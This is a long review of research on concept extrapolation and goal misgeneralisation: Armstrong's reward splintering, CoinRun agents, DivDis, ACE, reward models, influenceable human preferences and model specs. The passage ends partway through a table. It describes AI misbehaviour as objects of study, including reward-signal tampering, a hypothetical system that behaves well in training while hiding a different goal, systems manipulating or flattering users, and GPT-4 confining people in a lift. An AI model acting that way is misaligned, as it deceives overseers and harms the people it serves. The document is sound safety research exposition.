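He suggests two ways to loosen it. Designers can add examples of what they don't want, such as robots labelled as bad, so that the training reward itself covers the difference. Or they can name features that are free to vary. For example, good digestion and normal brain activity always occur together in the training data of a medical system trained on healthy people. Its designers could let the two vary independently and have the system focus on the brain.

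A car that learns from recorded trips to the airport shows why this choice matters. On every trip the passengers arrived alive, with their luggage, and the car was yellow. A car that preserves every feature of those trips will never drive much faster than the recorded ones did. Once its designers let the speed vary, it has to trade speed against the other features, and the recordings don't show that the passengers' lives matter more than the paint. The designers have to supply that information, either by listing what must stay fixed or by giving further examples. Armstrong warns that each extra freedom also creates new ways to go wrong. The method can spare designers from describing everything they value, but they still have to recognise which background features don't matter.

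### Objections from readers

The most detailed criticism in the comments on Armstrong's post was that, like the later Franklin primer, it doesn't distinguish a change in the environment from a change in the learner's model. A classifier that has learned to tell black cats from white dogs by colour leaves its training distribution when it meets white cats, but its features and probabilities are unchanged, so it hasn't refined anything. The commenter thought the difference mattered for prevention, because designers can deal with a changed environment by controlling what the system meets or by having it detect the change. If the system's own learning is the cause, they need to alter how it learns.

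Armstrong asked why the difference mattered, since a method for one case might well work for the other. The commenter agreed that once something has gone wrong, the remedies may be similar. Armstrong has a partial answer on the definitions, because in his framework a larger set of environments is a refinement even if the features stay the same. An observer can therefore describe the white cats as a split between colour and species. But the classifier won't find this split by itself, since it can't compare two models if it has only ever had one. The commenter pointed out that the features never change in many systems, from AIXI to most deep neural networks.

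The same commenter recommended avoiding splits by design. If a reward function refers only to sensor readings and motor commands, and every later model keeps those features, the reward function never has to be restated. This is a sound design for a thermostat, but for human values it brings back AIXI's incentive to interfere with its own reward signal. Armstrong's post treats that danger as another split. Alongside each feature of a rube, such as being red, a model can have a second feature for the signal "my detector reports red". The two always agree in training. A learner that comes to understand its detectors will see that they could differ and can ask which one it is supposed to care about, but it has no reason to ask if its reward was tied to the sensor from the start.

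A commenter on *Reward splintering for AI design* questioned whether concepts have to split before problems arise. In a system whose features apply by degrees, something might be an 84% match for a desirable feature and a 52% match for an undesirable one, even in familiar surroundings. The commenter suggested giving the undesirable match more weight. With equal weights, the score is 84 − 52 = +32, but if the undesirable match counts double, the score is 84 − 104 = −20 and the system holds back. This method doesn't require comparing models, but it also doesn't indicate when a concept has stopped being reliable.

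The critic of the cat-and-dog case also warned that uncertainty measures prevent many failures but will never catch them all. Armstrong replied that he saw detection as a matter of degree and was more interested in how a system could deal with such situations automatically. The warning also applies to his own method. A machine that never learns about metals, for example, will not ask about palladium, because a learner can find only the splits that its features can express.

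Armstrong later rewrote the formalism in category theory, a branch of mathematics about the maps between structures. In slides for a talk, he noted that it handled a change of environment well but did not properly include features or improvements to Q. Features and Q are the two of a model's three parts that change when a learner adopts a new theory. In an interview with AXRP, he said the framework had at least reassured him that he could express any change of ontology in it. He expected experiments to show whether it was useful for more than thinking.

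## Do learners that form several candidate meanings do better in experiments?

Most of the experiments relevant to Armstrong's proposal involve image classifiers and a video game called CoinRun. Another group had already used the game to show agents skilfully pursuing the wrong goal.

### Agents that go right instead of getting the coin

In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, which is the only reward. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them.

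In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on game levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still jumped and dodged well, but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same rewards throughout training, and "go right" seems to have been easier to learn.

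This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal that matched the intended one only in training. To distinguish it from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues test whether the agent's behaviour in the new situation is better explained as the pursuit of some reward function or as a routine with no goal. If the first explanation is better and the agent still earns little of the intended reward, its goal has misgeneralised.

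They found the same thing in mazes. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour and not the shape. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

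Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow an expert that did so. After training, they replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it even though it could observe that its rewards were now negative. They also gave the language model Gopher ten examples of evaluating sums, each with two unknown quantities that it had to ask about. Given sums with no unknowns, Gopher still asked at least one question, such as "What's 6?". A habit of asking people can therefore generalise wrongly too, which matters for any method that relies on a system to ask.

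If designers know which features might not always occur together, a simple remedy is to vary them separately in training. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which reproduced the original failure, reports that agents could handle coins placed anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level. Other tasks may need more variety. In a maze with cheese near the top right corner, the agent kept using position as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

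Informative levels may also be too rare to have much effect. If one training level in a thousand has the coin somewhere else, an agent that always goes right loses at most 0.1% of the available reward, so training for the highest average reward puts little pressure on it to change. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training for the lowest worst-case regret instead, where regret is the best possible reward on a level minus what the agent gets. The agent that always goes right would have high worst-case regret because it gets no reward on the rare level. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises worst-case regret. In grid-world tests, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on random levels, though they didn't always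 find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret.

All these remedies still need training levels where the coin is somewhere else and the reward is correct. The methods that form several candidate meanings are meant to work without that reward.

### Teaching models to use different features

Training many networks in the hope that they learn different rules doesn't work well. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) built pictures out of four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a small colour photograph. Each block alone was enough to predict the label in training. They trained 32 networks that differed only in their random starting values, and every one used only the handwritten digit. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias.

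Their method adds a penalty for models that are sensitive to the same parts of the input. The input gradient of a model shows how its prediction would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Training minimises

Σᵢ errorᵢ + λ · Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₖ ∇gᵢ(hₖ) · ∇gⱼ(hₖ),

where errorᵢ is the classification error of model i, hₖ holds the features of training picture k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The product of the two gradients is large when models i and j respond to the same things. The method needs no pictures beyond the labelled ones.

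To find out which block a model used, Teney and colleagues randomised the other three. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best model on each test, where guessing would score 50%.

| Models | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary networks | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| 96 networks with the penalty | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |
| Ordinary network trained with only that block informative | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |

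The penalty produced models that between them used all four blocks. It could not identify which block people cared about, so the researchers used the test results to pick the best model each time. The gains on real photographs were modest. On a set of pictures of six activities, with each activity shown in its usual setting during training, the best model's accuracy in unfamiliar settings rose from 64.9% to 67.1%. Teney and colleagues point out that the same pictures and labels could equally be used to train a model to recognise places.

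Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use unlabelled pictures from the new situation as well. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several outputs, called heads. The heads must all fit the labelled pictures, but their answers on the unlabelled ones should be statistically independent. The quantity to minimise is

Σᵢ L_fit(fᵢ) + λ₁ · Σᵢ≠ⱼ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ · Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ).

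L_fit is the error of head fᵢ on the labelled pictures. L_MI is the mutual information between two heads, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. L_reg keeps each head's answers in roughly the expected proportions, so that a head can't differ from the others just by labelling every new picture happy.

If heads were rewarded only for disagreeing, one head could always give the opposite answer to another while using the same feature. Penalizing mutual information avoids this, because each head's answer would perfectly predict the other's.

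The captioned faces show what the loss favours. The four rules that fit their labels are "smile", "caption", "both" and "at least one". If half of all faces smile and half the captions are "HAPPY", the mutual information in bits is:

| Rules that the two heads learn | Half of the unlabelled pictures mismatched | A tenth mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| "Smile" and "smile" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Smile" and "both" | 0.31 | 0.76 |
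| "Both" and "at least one" | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| "Smile" and "caption" | 0.00 | 0.53 |

When half the pictures have a caption that contradicts the face, the loss picks out exactly the two rules people would think of. When only a tenth do, that pair still scores best of the four, but its penalty is well above zero. Training can then lower the penalty by making the network's heads disagree about ordinary pictures, where the right answer is clear.

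After training, DivDis obtains labels for the pictures on which its heads disagree most and keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds. In the labelled set, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. They scored each method on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis got 82.4% right, compared with 34.8% for two independently trained networks. Using labels to choose between those two networks raised their score only to 36.0%, because neither had learned to recognise the birds. Lee and colleagues' own version of the gradient method got 33.4%.

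With 4 labels, DivDis also did better than two methods of retraining a network that used 128 labels. A larger test involved finding tumours in images from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data. DivDis scored 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best competing method.

DivDis loses its advantage when the misleading feature doesn't always predict the label and somebody has recorded which pictures are exceptions. With such records, an older method called JTT scored 86.7% on the original version of the bird data and DivDis scored 85.6%. On photographs of celebrities, JTT led by 81.1% to 55.0%. Without the records, DivDis led by 81.0% to 62.5% on the bird data and by 55.0% to 40.6% on the celebrity photographs. So DivDis is most useful when nobody knows beforehand what the exceptions are.

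### What the unlabelled pictures decide

Which parts of a picture can serve as separate features depends on the unlabelled pictures, as Armstrong showed in his AXRP interview with the example of doubled digits.

Suppose a classifier could label pictures of one digit above another by using any one quarter of the picture. If the unlabelled pictures mix whole digits, the two upper quarters always agree with each other, and so do the two lower ones, so the four possible rules reduce to two, "top" and "bottom". If all four quarters vary independently, four rules remain. Lee and colleagues likewise define two functions as equivalent if they give the same answer on every unlabelled picture.

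So a learner doesn't need to list every fragment in advance, but its candidates work only for the splits it has seen. For example, a learner that settled on "top" when whole digits stopped matching would face a new ambiguity once it met digits with mismatched halves.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) measured how sensitive these methods are to the unlabelled data. It compared DivDis with D-BAT, the method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022). D-BAT trains one model in the ordinary way, then trains a second to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on data from outside the training distribution.

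In pictures that paired a digit with a vehicle, DivDis did best when the digit indicated the correct vehicle in half the unlabelled pictures, and D-BAT did best when it indicated the wrong vehicle in all of them. At other proportions, accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower. D-BAT does worse because it trains the two models to disagree even about examples where both features point to the same answer. If half the unlabelled faces have matching captions, for example, it pushes the second model to call a smiling face captioned "HAPPY" sad. Benoit and colleagues prove that, in a simple two-dimensional case, the second model becomes the exact opposite of the first.

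This is awkward in practice because designers can't know the proportion of mismatched pictures without knowing which features can mismatch, which is what they want the method to discover.

The choice of network mattered too. Using the second-best combination of design and prior training instead of the best lowered scores by up to 20 points. Benoit and colleagues could choose unlabelled data that let one type of network succeed while another did no better than guessing, and could reverse the result with different data. They assumed throughout that somebody would pick the better candidate, so these failures came from the candidates and not from the choice between them.

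They saw no meaningful gain from more than two candidates, whereas Teney and colleagues did better with 96 models than with 8. One possible reason is that Teney's pictures contained four useful blocks and the digit-and-vehicle pictures only two.

### The captioned faces as a benchmark

Aligned AI made its captioned faces into a benchmark in 2022. An algorithm gets the labelled pictures and unlabelled ones, some with captions that contradict the face. It must produce one classifier for expressions and one for captions. Its score is their average accuracy on a set with equal numbers of each combination of expression and caption. An algorithm can score 0.75 without separating the two features, because if both classifiers use the caption, the caption classifier is always right and the expression classifier is right half the time.

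The task is harder when few of the unlabelled pictures are mismatched. Aligned AI therefore set two targets: the lowest share of mismatches at which an algorithm scores above 0.9, and the average score for shares from 0% to 30%. Its own methods scored 0.925 with 10% mismatched and averaged 0.903 over that range. It reported these as the best results so far, ahead of DivDis, which tends to do best when about 50% are mismatched.

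Low shares are the realistic case, because a system should notice that a concept has split before half the world has changed. But the company designed both the benchmark and the winning methods, and tuned one of those methods specifically for low shares, so their lead over DivDis is weak evidence of a general advantage.

One reader thought the task was closer to sorting pictures into groups than to coping with an unfamiliar world. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled pictures into four clusters, use the labelled ones to identify "happy" and "sad", and assign the other two clusters in both possible ways. The reader didn't expect this method to win, but it shows how much information the benchmark provides that a value learner wouldn't have. The benchmark specifies that there are two features, and it doesn't require the rules "both" and "at least one", which fit the labels equally well.

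### CoinRun with two candidate rewards

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied the same idea to an agent that acts. They knew of no earlier use of diversification in reinforcement learning. Their algorithm is called ACE, for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation", and the experiment went as follows:

1. They trained a standard agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end.
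2. The ACE agent also started from such levels, recording which situations gave a reward and which didn't. Each record held the last two images and the agent's action.
3. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly right and saving the images from the first 50 steps. It received no rewards there.
4. ACE compared these images with the training records and produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end, and the other to getting the coin.
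5. A person could look at one high-scoring image for each candidate and choose between them. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in levels of the new kind, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

A second version of the agent maximised the average of the two candidates instead of having a human choose between them. The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins and compared the agents with a baseline that only moved right, apart from random jumps and drops.

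| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Margin over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline that moves right | 55.50% | |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The baseline does so well because the coin is often on its path. The standard agent's small lead probably comes from avoiding monsters and lava, not from pursuing the coin. In one level, the standard agent passed the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent turned back to get the coin. In another, the standard agent stayed at the left, away from some monsters, while the ACE agent went straight to the coin in front of the monsters.

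Armstrong and colleagues describe the result after the human choice as "more than four-fold" the standard agent's improvement. This ratio compares the two agents' margins over the baseline, 16.20 and 3.63 points, so it depends heavily on the baseline score. A baseline two points higher would have made the gain almost nine-fold, and one two points lower would have made it about three-fold. The ACE agent got about a fifth more coins than the standard agent and failed in 28% of levels instead of 41%. With 50,000 test levels, luck in the choice of levels accounts for only a few tenths of a point, though repeated training runs might differ by more.

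The ACE agent also trained on levels like those in the test, which the standard agent did not. The extra 100,000 steps are only one two-thousandth of the standard agent's training, so they probably taught the ACE agent little about jumping. A fairer control would have given the standard agent the same extra steps with "go right" as its reward. A score for an agent trained on such levels with the true reward would also have shown how far 71.70% is from the best achievable.

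Averaging isn't cautious in general, although Armstrong and colleagues call the averaging agent "prudent". Averaging led Alice's robot through the lava. It does well here because the two goals hardly conflict, as the agent can usually visit both the coin and the wall. In Langosco and colleagues' version of the game, reaching the coin ends the level. If the same rule applied here, an agent that valued both would have to touch the wall first and then come back for the coin, which may be one reason the averaging agent got fewer coins than the agent with a single goal.

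The more serious limitation is that ACE is proprietary. The paper describes the algorithm's inputs and outputs, but not how it finds the two candidates. Readers therefore can't tell how much ACE relies on there being exactly two candidates, or on the difference between them being visible in a pair of images. *Goal Misgeneralization* independently confirmed the failure in CoinRun but did not test ACE.

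A reader of Aligned AI's announcement objected that very capable systems won't need such an algorithm, because any system that can do science would see that "go right" and "get the coin" fit the evidence equally well, and would test them or ask. This may be true of a system that is trying to find out what its designers want. But Shah and colleagues describe a possible system that knows what its designers intend, behaves well in training to avoid penalties, and has a different goal. Such a system could list both candidates without caring which was right.

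### Agents that ask a mentor

If an agent can recognise an unfamiliar situation, it can ask for help and may not need candidate goals. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea in CoinRun. The agent had trained with the coin at the right-hand end, and its mentor was a second agent that had trained with coins in random places. The paper tested each method on 1,000 levels.

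They first let the agent ask for help whenever it was unsure which action to take, and measured this uncertainty in five ways. With each measure, the agent did better than one without help, and all five worked about equally well. But the agent asked mostly after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there. It rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of a level, though the coin's position was the real difference from training.

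They then used an anomaly detector, a program that scores how unusual an input looks. It worked better on the agent's internal features than on the raw image. Even so, it only matched an agent that asked at random moments, which clearly beat the five measures of uncertainty. Some random questions come early in a level, while the mentor can still lead the agent to the coin.

To see how much the timing could improve, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs, in the test levels themselves, to decide when to ask. Both did far better than all the other methods. The one given the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given only the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's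 features don't represent the coin at all. Training hadn't required them to, since going right was enough.

Benjamin Plaut, one of the paper's four authors, also worked on the theorems about asking for help. Those theorems assume that the agent can reliably measure how unfamiliar an input is, which this agent could not do. The result also supports Armstrong's advice to check for splits against the original training data. ACE compared new images with stored ones, and the stored images still showed the coin even if an agent trained on them had learned to ignore it.

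Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, extended the test to 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. The agent could hand over control to an expert and take it back, with a penalty for each step under the expert's control. It never interacted with the expert during training. The researchers compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand over, using more than 2,600 trained policies. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a policy trained with access to the expert and the test environment.

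Designers who can't see the test environment must choose a method some other way. Danesh and colleagues simulated the situation on the training tasks, using a deliberately weakened copy of the agent in place of the agent and the agent itself in place of the expert. This worked well enough that they attribute the remaining gap to the simplicity of the rules for asking, not to how they chose among them.

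### Reward models for language systems

Language systems often learn values through a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Developers then train the language system to produce answers that score well. An ambiguity in the comparisons can therefore affect everything the system learns from those scores.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, examined one public reward model and 160,800 pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used GPT-4 Turbo to label each answer for the two intended features and 17 others, such as eloquence and positive tone, that the reward model might pick up by accident. They then estimated how much each feature added to the reward model's score.

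Training on the pairs mostly had the intended effect. Harmlessness lowered an answer's score by 0.85 points before the training and raised it by 2.09 afterwards. The contribution of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The reward model agreed with people on 74% of the pairs, up from 57%. In the other 26%, it gave the rejected answer a higher score even though it had been trained on these pairs. In 8% of all pairs, it agreed with people before the training but not afterwards.

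Many of these pairs were ambiguous. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training, but in only 34% of those it got wrong both times. Since two separately trained models often rejected the same human choices, some of the "errors" may be doubtful human labels. Revel and colleagues also rewrote answers in a more positive tone, which often made the reward model disagree with people more. The model's scores evidently depended partly on tone when they should have depended on helpfulness and harmlessness.

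They studied one reward model at a time, so their results don't show whether several would have done better. Training an ensemble of reward models and treating disagreement among them as a warning may not help if the models differ only in their random starting values. In the picture experiments, 32 such networks all relied on the same digit, and a set of reward models could likewise all learn to reward a cheerful tone. DivDis would instead train the models to differ on unlabelled answers that are cheerful but unhelpful, or helpful but not cheerful. Rewritten answers like those of Revel and colleagues could serve as these examples.

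## What if people's own concepts are unsettled or change?

In DivDis, a person labels the pictures its heads disagree about, and in ACE, a person chooses between two candidate goals. Both methods assume that the person knows the answer. Usually they do, but their concepts may not settle a new case. People also change their minds, sometimes because of what the system has done.

### Unexpressed and undefined preferences

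Alice would have paid $3 to avoid an overnight flight, though she forgot to put this in her reward function. Her preference existed before anyone asked, so a well-chosen question could reveal it. Armstrong describes a different case, in which someone genetically engineers human-like beings who strongly want to be slaves but don't enjoy it. In ordinary life, getting what one wants and being content usually go together, so people rarely have to rank them. If asked what would be best for these beings, people may give an answer, but they may not have held that view before the question.

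One sign of an undefined preference is that people's answers depend on the question's wording. Suppose a learner asks many people whether to let the beings serve. If the question mentions the beings' wishes first, 80% say yes, and if it mentions their misery first, 30% do. With 1,000 answers to each wording, the learner can estimate both percentages to within about 3 points, but the answers don't show which wording to trust. Collecting more won't help, because the overall majority depends on how often the learner uses each wording. The majority is "yes" if more than 40% of the questions use the first wording and "no" if fewer do.

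A learner that treats every answer as a noisy report of one true preference will become confident even when the person has no settled preference. Realizability fails in that case, and a larger hypothesis class can't fix it, because there is no true preference for the class to contain.

People may give unstable answers because they have no defined preference, or because they misread the question or answered carelessly. If groups that answered differently agree once they have more time and better information, they probably had the preference all along. If their final view depends on which argument they heard first, they probably had no settled preference. Discussion may still give them one, but whoever arranged the discussion will have helped create it. A learner can't distinguish mistakes from missing preferences by watching behaviour alone, for the same reason that it can't separate a person's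 biases from their goals.

### Honour, gender and happiness

Armstrong uses history to show that people have faced such splits many times. "Honour" once covered integrity, reputation, fame, respect, the privileges of rank or birth, and chastity. In some societies these seemed to be one thing. Few people today would treat a question about somebody's integrity as a question about their birth or sexual history. If an old document tells a system to "act honourably", a modern reader can at least list the possible meanings and choose one.

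The concept of gender is splitting now, though Armstrong points out that the process began long ago. In middle-class Victorian England, a person's gender determined how they dressed, how they could behave in public, whether they could vote or own property once married, and whether they would have a job. In other periods and social classes it determined far less. People who disagree about the concept today may each have a clear view of it, so a learner that assumes they share one meaning will mistake their disagreement for noise in their answers.

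"Happiness" still works well as a concept for most purposes. It usually occurs together with smiling, saying "I am happy", certain brain chemicals and being a creature with a continuing life. Some of these already occur separately, since a person with frozen face muscles can be happy without smiling. Armstrong would also count people who can't form new memories as capable of happiness, but he would find another word for a simple program that prints "I am happy" forever. A harder case, which may arise in future, is a piece of a human brain that loops forever through the feelings "I am happy" and "I want this moment to repeat forever".

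Such decisions matter most for a system that has to increase happiness. If its designers decide that people who can't form memories lack "true" happiness, the system may sacrifice those people's happiness to other goals.

### Extending a concept by people's own standards

Armstrong proposes that a learner should extend a concept in a way that people themselves would consider good. It can start with why they valued the old concept. For example, people value happiness mainly as a feeling, so if smiles and feelings no longer go together, the learner should go by the feelings. It can then apply more general standards, such as consistency, simplicity, caution, respect for the individual and analogy with other values. These standards are themselves preferences about how other preferences should develop.

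Applied to the looping brain, the standards might point in these directions:

| Standard | Does the loop count as happy? |
|---|---|
| Follow the reason people value happiness | Yes, because it has the feeling |
| Respect what the individual wants | Yes, because it wants to continue |
| Prefer simple definitions | Yes, because "happiness is a feeling" needs no exceptions |
| Be cautious about unprecedented cases | No |
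| Compare with values such as friendship and achievement | No, because those need a life that moves on |

A three-to-two split among the standards doesn't settle the matter, since there is no reason to weight them equally. Some of them could also support the other side. For example, respect for the individual may not apply if the loop has too little continuity to be an individual.

When the standards run out, Armstrong would have the learner accept that several extensions are possible, blend them cautiously and stop expecting to learn more. The way it blends them can matter as much as the candidates do. Suppose a system has 100 units of resources, and one unit can support either one happy person or 1,000 happy loops. One candidate meaning counts people and loops equally, and the other counts only people. The best plan under three blending rules is:

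| What the system maximises | Units for people | Units for loops |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two candidates | 0 | 100 |
| Sum of their logarithms | 50 | 50 |
| The lower of the two | 100 | 0 |

The split also depends on which candidate meanings the learner includes. If it includes three slightly different versions of the meaning that counts loops, maximizing the sum of logarithms leaves only 25 units for people.

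A critic can therefore object that the proposal gives no result until someone chooses the standards, their weights and the blending rule, and that this choice then determines the result. Appealing to people's views about which standards are best doesn't answer the objection, because someone must then choose how to weigh and combine those views. Armstrong's position is more defensible if all the remaining candidates are tolerable, because then it matters less which of them the learner favours. People also extend their own concepts this way. A child who has learned to be "well-behaved" later discovers that being lawful differs from being good, and has to work out which to follow. But the looping brain shows that a candidate can meet most of the standards and still lead the learner to devote all its resources to something that is worthless by another candidate's definition.

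### When the reward function itself changes

People's judgements can also change over time, partly under the system's influence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their dynamic-reward MDP extends the ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) with a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which includes their preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and an action can change θ as well as the outside world.

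In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a believer, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self. The two Bobs judge the system's actions differently:

| Who judges | Showing conspiracy theories | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Believing Bob | +100 | −100 |

Each Bob applies his numbers to every round, including rounds in which he would be the other Bob. No plan is best by both sets of numbers, so designers have to decide whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding. Over ten rounds, these lead the system to show conspiracy theories as follows:

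| Notion of alignment | Whose judgement counts | If Bob starts as himself | If Bob starts as a believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is in each round | Always | Always |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | Always | Always |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | Never | Always |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been in each round without the system | Never | Once, then never |
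| Constrained real-time reward | Bob in each round, but the system may not change how his mind develops | Never | Never |
| Myopic reward | Bob as he is now, looking one round ahead | Never | Always |
| Privileged reward | The Bob that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Both Bobs, who must each find the plan at least as good as doing nothing | Never | Never |

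Real-time reward can favor converting Bob, even though scoring each moment by what he thinks at the time sounds respectful. Over two rounds, converting him earns −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three rounds, converting him earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 30, so the system converts him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for problems with two reward functions and a change that the system can't undo. If the person's long-run average reward would be higher after the change, then over a long enough period the plan that maximizes real-time reward always influences them.

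Final reward is worse because it leaves out ordinary Bob's −100, so converting him raises the score even over a single round. Carroll and colleagues think it resembles the usual way of training language models on human comparisons, in which people judge an answer after reading it. Such training can reward an answer for flattering or misleading the reader into approving of it.

Optimizing Bob's initial reward protects him if he starts as ordinary Bob, but it also keeps him a believer if he starts as one. If an accident turned the believer back into ordinary Bob, the system would convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the system regularly may not help, because if the system has kept Bob a believer, he will ask for the same treatment again.

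Initial reward can also push people away from their starting preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that follows his initial ambition keeps encouraging him to write even after he has become miserable. Natural shifts reward fails in the same way, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the system.

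A myopic system has less opportunity to persuade people over a long period, but it can still do damage in one step. Clickbait, for example, gets more attention now but makes readers trust the site less later. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid most of these problems by doing very little, and in most of the paper's examples, constrained real-time reward makes the system do nothing. Inaction is a serious drawback for a teaching or therapy system, whose purpose is to change people.

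Privileged reward works if designers choose the right Bob, and most people would choose the ordinary one. But Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and a system can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge when she is tired, but when she is energised she wants it, even for times when she is tired. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob, although others would call the nudge paternalistic. No rule based only on the rewards and how they change can treat the two cases differently. Designers could add more facts to the model, but they would first need to know which facts make an influence legitimate.

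Some defenders of real-time reward could argue that if ordinary Bob really objects to a lifetime as a believer, he should report a much larger penalty than −100. Carroll and colleagues answer that believing Bob could then raise his own figure, and so on without end. Adding the two Bobs' rewards assumes that they share a common scale, and the dispute depends on whether they do. Carroll and colleagues use tiny examples and assume that the designers already know every reward function a person could come to have. This assumption makes their negative results stronger, since the problem remains even without any uncertainty about what each Bob wants.

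The earlier methods make the same choice implicitly. AIXI and Q-learning maximise real-time reward, meaning rewards as people give them. Inverse reward design works from a function that Alice wrote once, which is closer to initial reward. If people change what they mean by "happy", a system of the first kind follows the new meaning and has an incentive to influence it, while one based on inverse reward design keeps following the old meaning.

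Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could also describe a society whose shared values change. Suppose a system had learned from Victorian employers to help everyone lead a "proper" life. Neither initial reward nor natural shifts reward would distinguish moral progress from other changes in values. Under initial reward, the system would keep steering married women away from paid work, and the better it did this, the fewer people would have experiences that might lead them to object. Natural shifts reward would let the system follow whatever changes would have happened without it, including changes for the worse, and if the system had enough influence, it would be hard to know what those changes would have been.

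### Written principles for language models

Companies that build language models already have to deal with unsettled terms, because they use ordinary language to set out how a model should behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude models. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with an example in which GPT-4 plays a robot lift operator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids letting a human come to harm. The robot had heard that a deadly virus was spreading and that everyone must stay indoors. When a couple asked for the lobby, GPT-4 decided to lock them in the lift for their safety. It later released them, reasoning that confinement might do more harm than good.

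He and colleagues describe how such principles reach a model in constitutional AI, the method that Anthropic introduced:

1. A model that tries to be as helpful as possible answers harmful requests.
2. A copy of the model criticises each answer in the light of a principle drawn at random, and the original model revises the answer. This happens several times, with a new principle each time.
3. Developers train a new model on the revised answers.
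4. The new model writes pairs of answers, and a judging model picks the one that better fits a random principle. Developers use these choices as rewards for further training.

The principle therefore affects the trained model only through how other models interpreted it in steps 2 and 4. If the judging model takes "harm" to mean physical injury in one comparison and hurt feelings in the next, the training data contain both meanings. *Mind the Gap* (2026) makes the same point about human annotators, who have to settle conflicts between principles themselves when they rank answers.

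*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for weak points in these documents by finding requests that models handle differently. The researchers started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, sampled 150,000 pairs, and had language models write requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph, without caveats, promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will "definitely" halve its IT costs.

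Twelve models answered each request, and Claude 4 Opus scored every answer on two values, from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly for it). Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement on a request as the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever value divided the models more. Their threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the result when six models score 6 and six score 3. Of about 300,000 varied requests, more than 70,000 divided most of the models.

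They then had three models judge whether the answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. An answer failed if most of the judges rated it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Sample of 1,000 requests | All five models pass | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
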